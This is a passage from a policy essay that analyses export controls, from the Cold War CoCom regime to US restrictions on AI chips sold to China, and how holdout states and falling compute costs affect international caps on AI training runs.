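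No single feature separates the measures that survived from the rest. The EU needed no outside consent for its airline charge but still gave way. The shipping framework had the support of the International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, but member states still postponed it. Only the border charge combined a single decision-maker with an industry that would suffer from a retreat. It was also introduced slowly and treats foreign and domestic goods alike. Because it had all these features at once, the case can't show which of them mattered.

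The sample has only five cases and leans towards disputes that became public. Threats may succeed more often than the table suggests, because when a government drops a plan after a private phone call, the case goes unrecorded. They may also succeed less often, because some failed threats are never reported. Most of the recent cases involve one American administration unusually willing to impose tariffs, but other governments have used the tactic too. In 2012, China, India, Russia and the Obama administration all opposed the EU.

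The threats seem to have worked where each supporter could lose far more than the measure was worth to it, as in Jamaica or Canada. An agreement among states that depend heavily on the outsider will therefore probably not hold unless they can compensate any member the outsider punishes.

### Why small holdouts rarely retaliate

Suppose a small holdout buys 0.1% of a bloc's exports and sells the bloc half of its own. If the holdout cut off trade with the bloc, the bloc would lose 0.1% of its exports and the holdout would lose half. Nobody would believe a threat to do this, and a haven has even less reason to make one, because it depends on customers from the countries it would be threatening.

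The exceptions are small states that control something members need. In 1987, Iceland could hint that the future of a NATO air base was in doubt. Liberia, which opposed the shipping framework in 2025, runs one of the world's largest ship registries. This gives it a lot of influence when votes count tonnage. Kazakhstan's minerals may be why the United States was alarmed to see it join both AI groups.

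Small states can also rely on the power of a large outsider. Several of the 23 governments that met in Moscow in 2012 had little air traffic with Europe and could not have put serious pressure on the EU by themselves. Their objections carried weight because of China's aircraft orders.

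## Denying supply: export controls from the Cold War to AI chips

Members of the ozone treaty stopped selling CFCs to outsiders, but an outsider could end the ban by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits. Under supply denial, suppliers agree not to sell a good to a rival because they do not want the rival to have it, so the rival cannot end the ban in either way.

An agreement like this is only as strict as its least strict supplier. Suppose a buyer wants 30 machines a year and five countries can each make 20. If four refuse to sell, the fifth can deliver 20 right away and expand to supply the rest, probably at a higher price now that its competitors have left. The four have lost their sales and delayed the buyer by a year or two. If only one country can make the machine, its government can stop the buyer without other countries' help. A stage of production with so few suppliers is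 called a chokepoint.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris around the start of 1950. Its membership grew to 17: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and agreed not to sell listed goods to communist countries without one another's consent.

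CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government issued its own licences and prosecuted its own companies. Decisions had to be unanimous, so the member least willing to restrict trade could keep an item off the control lists, and the strictest member could block an exceptional sale of a listed item.

Britain and France wanted more trade with Eastern Europe and got the lists cut sharply in 1954. During the Korean War, members had accepted tighter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. Under a 1951 American law, any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose its aid, but no ally did.

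The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), attributes changes in CoCom's effectiveness largely to American leadership. Allies cooperated best when the lists stuck to goods of clear military value and the United States applied the rules to its own companies, which it often did not do. For much of the 1970s it asked for more exceptions than any other member, then stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan.

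### The pipeline and the propellers

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from selling equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European firms held many of the contracts, and several were building turbines to General Electric designs. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to firms using American designs and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

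The European governments wanted the gas and the jobs. France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, to ship its compressors, and Britain told its companies to deliver. The United States blacklisted the firms that did. Europeans pointed out that Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union a year earlier, which helped American farmers. He lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982 in return for little more than a promise of joint studies, and the pipeline opened in 1984.

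CoCom's worst known leak came from companies in two loyal member states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could cut along nine axes at once, and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The contract was worth about $17 million. The sellers described the machines on the export papers as a simpler model that CoCom allowed.

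Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines that could cut submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter, and the US Navy finds submarines by listening for them. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government at first found nothing wrong and confirmed the sale only in 1987. Congress then barred both suppliers from the American market for three years. How much the machines helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before they arrived. Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement afterwards, but the Soviet Union kept the machines in Leningrad.

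### How neutral states came into line

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland could not join CoCom without giving up their neutrality, and goods could reach the Soviet Union through them. In 1951 Switzerland quietly agreed to keep its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc at roughly their earlier level, and Sweden made a similar informal arrangement. Both could still say publicly that they took no part in the embargo.

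Transit became a bigger problem once small computers were worth smuggling. In November 1983 customs officers in Hamburg and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that had gone to South Africa and was on its way to the Soviet Union. The United States then offered companies in neutral countries American technology with as little paperwork as companies in CoCom members faced, if their governments controlled re-exports about as strictly as members did. Otherwise, licences would be slow and might not be granted. By the end of the decade Austria, Sweden and Switzerland had all tightened their rules, because their industries needed American computers far more than their economies needed the transit trade.

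CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, gives no member a veto over another's sales and still needs consensus to change its control lists. It was of little use when the United States decided to keep AI chips from China.

### American law on foreign chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for China that fell just under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to these chips.

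Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a rule about goods leaving American ports would have missed much of the trade. The foreign direct product rule deals with this in two steps:

1. A good made entirely abroad falls under American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is itself a product of such technology.
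2. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American design software or machines. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, even one that a Chinese engineer designed.

Reagan tried a similar control in 1982 and failed, because the European firms he targeted already had the turbine designs and their governments ordered them to deliver. TSMC, by contrast, needs American spare parts, software updates and service engineers every month, and Taiwan's government does not want to arm China. The rule is strong only where foreign firms depend on continuing American supplies and their governments are willing to go along with it.

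### The Netherlands and Japan

The machines that print chips are harder for the United States to control, because it does not make the best ones. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. ASML also sells an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Chinese factories can make fairly advanced designs with DUV by printing the same layer several times, though with more waste.

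In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington to control some of this older equipment too. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced DUV machines in September. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended American law to more foreign-made equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. The two allies therefore had to write their own controls to avoid being subject to American ones.

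Congress may now take that choice away. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls and would penalise foreign companies whose governments did not, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Its backers want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the end-of-year recess. ASML earns about 20% of its sales in China, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut its 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales are at risk and that the company could no longer service machines already in China. Losing that service may hurt China more than losing new machines, because the machines need constant maintenance.

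On 30 November the trade ministers of Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections, according to a Politico report relayed by the Chinese state agency Xinhua in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's own initiative. European governments made the same complaint in 1982, but ordering ASML to ignore the law would be much riskier because it depends on American parts in a way the turbine makers did not.

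### The H200 sales

The United States, however, loosened its controls on the chips themselves. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review.

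The text in the Federal Register set fairly strict conditions. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, so if it ships 400,000 chips to American customers, it can ship at most 200,000 to China. The sales must not make American buyers wait longer, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Commerce approved about ten Chinese buyers, but in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the quantity of chips shipped was still "trivial" (ChinaTechNews, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for perhaps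 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, well under half of what ByteDance and Tencent alone could have bought. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

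### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by sending its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, paying for the computing time and downloading the finished model. In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS took the position that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023 a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, but it could still rent them. BIS restated the licence rule in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

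The Commerce Department acted on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
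- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, and the threshold is about 750 such chips. A training run that uses 10,000 of these chips for 90 days would need chips totaling 160 million units, and a customer limited to 750 would take 1,200 days to finish it.

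The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group. A company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Chips spread out this way would be nearly useless for one large training run but good enough for answering users' questions. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt altogether, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

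The rule followed the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The number of chips that reach China this way is unknown because customs data don't record smuggling, and outside estimates for a single year differ by more than a factor of ten.

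### Why hosts give way

Malaysia and Singapore are in a similar position to Austria and Switzerland in the 1980s. The United States cannot remove chips already in a Johor data centre, but it can refuse to license new ones, and a data centre that cannot buy new chips loses its customers within a few years. Stan adds that the Commerce Department threatened import restrictions and blacklisting in connection with countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore had already let American agents inspect Megaspeed's sites alongside its own police in 2025.

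Pressing one host at a time has the same weakness as the 2009 tax treaties, because the business can move from the five named countries to others not yet on the list. But the data-centre rule applies worldwide, much like the single agreement covering every haven that Johannesen and Zucman recommended for bank secrecy. An operator in a sixth country gains nothing from being off the list if it still needs American chips and its supplier knows who the operator's customers are. Its best option is to hide those customers behind shell companies, so the rule depends heavily on suppliers checking carefully enough to notice.

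The United States rewards some hosts instead. In late November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) opened the way for tens of billions of dollars of chips to go to Qatar, a small state with money and cheap energy that might otherwise become a haven.

Qatar is also one of the first signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain pact that the United States and its partners announced in mid-November under Pax Silica. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) lists eight other signatories, the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission are due to follow. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)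 counts ten signatories instead of nine.

The signatories promised to protect AI technology whose illegal transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage, and to identify infrastructure open to Chinese interference. They set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Unlike CoCom, the pact has no common list of controlled goods and gives members no veto over one another's sales. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the wider initiative but notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The Dutch can sign the pact and still oppose the MATCH Act, because the pact commits them to none of the controls Congress wants.

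### What China can make for itself

No comparable pressure works on China, which is the target of the controls and has the customers, engineers and public money to build its own chip industry. It is unclear how fast it can do so.

Chinese companies publish few production figures. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 4% figure matches the one Mahmood gave without a source. McGuire supports the controls, but he based his estimate on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make.

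Quality is easier to check. Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, is rated at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H200, which the United States was willing to license, is rated at about 990 trillion, and its B200, which China is not allowed to buy, at about 2,500 trillion. The 910C is therefore close to the H200 but only about a third as fast as the B200. Huawei partly makes up for this by wiring more chips together, which uses more electricity.

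Some of Huawei's chips were made abroad. TSMC produced more than two million silicon dies for a customer that turned out to be supplying Huawei, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly. Kessler thought Huawei could make only a fifth as many in a year. TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024. Deceiving this one supplier may have added more to China's chip supply than several years of smuggling, much as one falsified sale got past CoCom.

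China's main contract manufacturer, SMIC, has to print its best chips on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which limits how many usable chips it gets from each wafer. China also needs the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and South Korean and American firms lead in making it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", though he was defending the administration's policy.

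### Did the controls buy time?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia chips because they were better, and Huawei struggled to sell its own. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. By August 2026, James judged that the H200 had come too late because Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. ASML likewise argues that a forced cutoff of chipmaking machines would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Nvidia and ASML both lose money from the controls, so their argument needs checking, but it could still be right.

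Supporters reply that China had decided on self-reliance long before the controls. It set up a large state fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. The controls may still have made Chinese companies take those decisions more seriously. Supporters can also cite Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

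The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether the controls drove Chinese buyers to Huawei. If they did, relaxing them should have brought many buyers back, but the Chinese government rationed the imports. That suggests Beijing now wants a domestic industry for its own sake and would protect it whatever Washington did. But the controls may be why Beijing came to want one, and a single episode can't show whether they were.

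I suspect both sides are right, but about different goods. The limits on machines seem to have delayed China, since its factories still cannot make the best chips in quantity. The delay might have been longer if the controls had all taken effect at once. Chinese customers stocked up on ASML's machines while governments negotiated, and China's share of the company's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024. The limits on finished chips did more to help Huawei, because they removed its strongest competitor from a market it could partly serve.

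It is unclear how much that time was worth. With perhaps a twentieth of the chip output, Chinese companies still release models only months behind the American ones, partly because they could rent computing power abroad and partly because they have learned to train with less. InternetUA cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who think China could lead in large language models by 2030. A lead in chips doesn't guarantee a similar lead in AI, and a government that wants to bargain with its lead has to do so before the lead shrinks.

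### When the leading state changes its mind

CoCom's unanimity rule slowed decisions, but it also stopped the United States from selling a listed good to Moscow without the other members' consent. Nothing similar limits American policy on AI chips.

| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to slower chips designed for China | Tighter |
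| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | New administration says it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to firms at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | That extension suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 licences reviewed case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale renting abroad | Tighter |

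BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), abandoned the year it was published, was the most ambitious of these rules. It would have added controls on the weights of some advanced models, so that a finished model could not freely leave the country. Companies and allied governments protested, and a new president took office five days after its publication. BIS formally removed most of it only with the November 2026 rule.

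A state targeted by export controls may control other supplies that it can restrict in return, and Chinese pressure of this kind led the United States to suspend its ownership rule. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* had extended controls to thousands of subsidiaries at once. Within weeks, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose refining it dominates. These included a licence requirement for some foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value, which closely copied the American method. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year, with the American suspension running from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

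Trade talks affected enforcement too. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restricting Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, rather than the agency that normally writes such rules.

These reversals make it harder to keep allies' support. In 2023 the Dutch government asked ASML to give up sales in order to slow Chinese chipmaking, and in 2026 the American government licensed Nvidia to sell finished chips to China. European officials who remember the pipeline dispute will recognise the pattern from American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Chinese AI companies have concluded that committing to Nvidia's chips, which also ties their engineers to Nvidia's software for years, is a poor bet if the next licence depends on the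 outcome of a summit.

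## Limits on computing power: a chip-rich outsider and a small host compared

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, but a cap on training runs would also have to cover the chips that companies already own. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead is still growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

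### Who hosts, owns and makes the chips

Those shares are based on where the chips are located, and most other states host very little. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found no major AI data centre known to be working in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's major known sites together seem to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon and Anthropic use.

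Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that compute is outside the United States. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

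The chips come from elsewhere. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's estimate.

Which government could enforce a cap depends on where data centres are located and where companies are based. A government can inspect any data centre on its soil, and it can fine a company based there for what the company does abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of them, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one, while four are on Vietnamese soil. Liu and Turobov warn that neither having a position on its territory nor being home to the company that holds it is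 enough on its own to give a government control.

The figures for China are the least certain. Epoch's country shares rely on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced chips go through Taiwan for packaging. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so its share of compute is only about 10%. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies roughly 1.3 million from other sources. If the world had about 17 million at the time, as Stanford HAI's figures suggest, China's share was between about 10% and 17%.

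Trade records don't settle how much computing power China has. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data they use as a lower bound. Nobody has a full list of data centers either. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest, including some still under construction, account for only about 27% of the world's compute, and that three of them are in China. Even at 17%, China would have less than a quarter of the American share, so the United States would still be the larger power by a wide margin.

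### How long it takes to break a cap

A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful ones during training, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. That is about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A small host with 1,000 such chips does 3.5 × 10^22 a day, and an outsider with 100,000 does 3.5 × 10^24.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
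|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 9.5 months | 19 days |

The last column matches Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The times in that column are optimistic, because a single run on so many chips would probably waste a larger share of their computing power.

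The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A small host therefore can't train anything like today's best models. If members capped runs at 10^25 FLOP, the small host would need nine and a half months of uninterrupted computing to reach the cap, while the chip-rich outsider would need three days. More small states could exceed a stricter cap. At 10^24, the small host could finish a forbidden run in a month, and it would have more to offer foreign companies because members would be forbidding more runs.

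A host could also try to grow. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 1,000 chips cost $30 million, which almost any government could afford, and 100,000 cost $3 billion, not counting buildings and power. Building a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that speed matters more to developers than cheap power or low taxes. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its value. They rank the United Arab Emirates first and the United States second, mostly because big projects move quickly in both. A small state can offer fast permits, but other governments would have two years to notice the construction and cut off the chips.

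### The same cap three years later

A fixed cap on computing power weakens as engineers clean the training data better, change the model's design or adjust how it learns. The best-supported estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates from Epoch AI, Amodei and a team of academics, and all three are between threefold and fourfold efficiency gains a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

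If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 27, or 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. The host's 1,000 chips could then do it in 107 days instead of eight years. Chip performance per dollar also rises by about 50% a year. If the host spent the same money on new chips after three years, it would have 3.3 times the computing power and would need 32 days. An outsider with 100,000 chips can do the 10^26 FLOP needed today in 29 days.

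The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 of today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 19 minutes |

The sixtyfold rate is the top of the range given in Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*, and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, where Barnett works, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. For each level of ability on a benchmark index, the analysis tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose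 developers are widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. The nineteen-minute figure is also so implausible that it suggests the rate could not last three years.

But the estimate does measure how little computing power a latecomer needs to match what a leader has already shown to be possible, which would matter to a small host. That requirement could fall faster than threefold.

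Better algorithms may also help a small host less than expected. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more at larger scale: the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A host limited to 1,000 chips would gain less from discoveries like these. If this is right, a cap that held would itself slow the fall in the computing power needed for a given capability, because fewer people would be working at the scale where such gains appear.

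A government has to lower its cap every year to keep blocking the same ability. If the computing power needed for that ability falls to a third each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Ten chips, few enough to fit in a cupboard, could reach that in 107 days.

All of this brings the small host closer to a fixed level of dangerous capability, but it does not help the host catch up with the leaders. The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, an unrestrained outsider could do a training run of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP three years from now, which would take the host's 1,000 chips about a thousand years.

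### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centres. The sites must keep exchanging model updates over ordinary long-distance connections, which are much slower than the cables inside one building, but engineers are getting better at working around this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together.

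One site of that size would take 19 months to reach 10^26. Twenty of them would take 29 days if they lost no time to communication, and two months if they lost half their time to it. The sites could be in twenty countries, each of which would look like a minor holdout.

Inspectors could respond by limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for training with other groups. This only works where inspectors have physical access, so it could hold members to the agreement but would do nothing about a state that refuses to join. For such a state, Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or leaving the problem to intelligence agencies, but admits that competent adversaries might hide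 the traffic.

### Published weights

A holdout doesn't need to train a model if someone else publishes the weights. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and copying that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The host that needed eight years to train such a model could instead download it and run many copies.

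In that case, if negotiators counted training compute, the usual leakage fraction would be close to zero because the holdout has trained nothing, even though the ability would have spread to every country.

The outsider with the most chips is not necessarily the worst source of leakage. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times the compute. But American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies have specialised in open ones. If China stayed out of a cap and its companies went on publishing, every small state would get models less than a year behind the best. If the United States stayed out and kept its models closed, small states would depend on access that Washington can withdraw. Washington did so in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access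 to its Mythos and Fable models (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*), though it later lifted the restriction.

Capabilities also leak from closed models, though less than from open ones. A developer abroad can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and thieves can steal a model's weights.

A government that refuses a cap to gain an advantage would also have good reason to forbid companies from publishing model weights, since that would give the advantage away. Chinese companies publish partly to win customers while they are behind, and they might stop if they took the lead. It is therefore hard to predict how open a large outsider would be. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

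### One violation or the total

A cap meant to prevent a dangerous model, such as one that could help design a pathogen, fails as soon as anyone trains it. Deleting the model afterwards would not restore members' confidence because, as Barnett points out, weights are so easy to copy that a government could not prove it had destroyed every copy.

If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP or more, only chip-rich states can do it today. While one of them remains outside the agreement, a small state's refusal to join makes almost no difference, because the dangerous training run can already happen elsewhere. Small holdouts matter once the large states have joined, and they matter more each year as the computing power required falls. There are also many of them, so small individual risks add up. If 20 small hosts each had an independent 5% chance of producing the dangerous model, the chance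 that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If members instead want to slow the replacement of workers by machines, the total number of chips matters. Suppose each chip did the work of two office workers. The American share of a world stock of 17 million chips would do the work of about 25 million people, and the small host's chips would do the work of 2,000. Even with a hundred times as many chips, the host would hardly affect anyone's wages.

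A cap that keeps two rivals level is a mixed case. One violator ruins it, but only if that violator is the rival.

| Purpose of the cap | Does one violator defeat it? | Worse outsider now | Worse outsider in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a particular dangerous model | Yes | Chip-rich state | Either |
| Keep a dangerous ability away from the public | Yes, by publishing weights | Whichever publishes | Whichever publishes |
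| Keep two rivals level | Only if it is the rival | Chip-rich state | Chip-rich state |
| Slow the replacement of workers | No | Chip-rich state | Chip-rich state |
| Limit electricity use | No | Chip-rich state | Chip-rich state |

"Either" in the first row assumes that the efficiency gains reach small operators, that the cap stays where it was, and that the chip-rich state has not already trained the model, though it probably would have by then.

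The large outsider is at least visible to members, because runs on 100,000 chips need power stations and thousands of staff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage their largest projects. They doubt that this world would be stable and rate its risk of war as high. The threat would also stop working against projects small enough to hide.

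### What the chokepoint states could do

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host few of the world's AI chips, but nobody can make the best ones without TSMC's factories, ASML's lithography machines and fast memory. Most of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese firms supply chemicals and other machines. The United States leads in chip design and design software.

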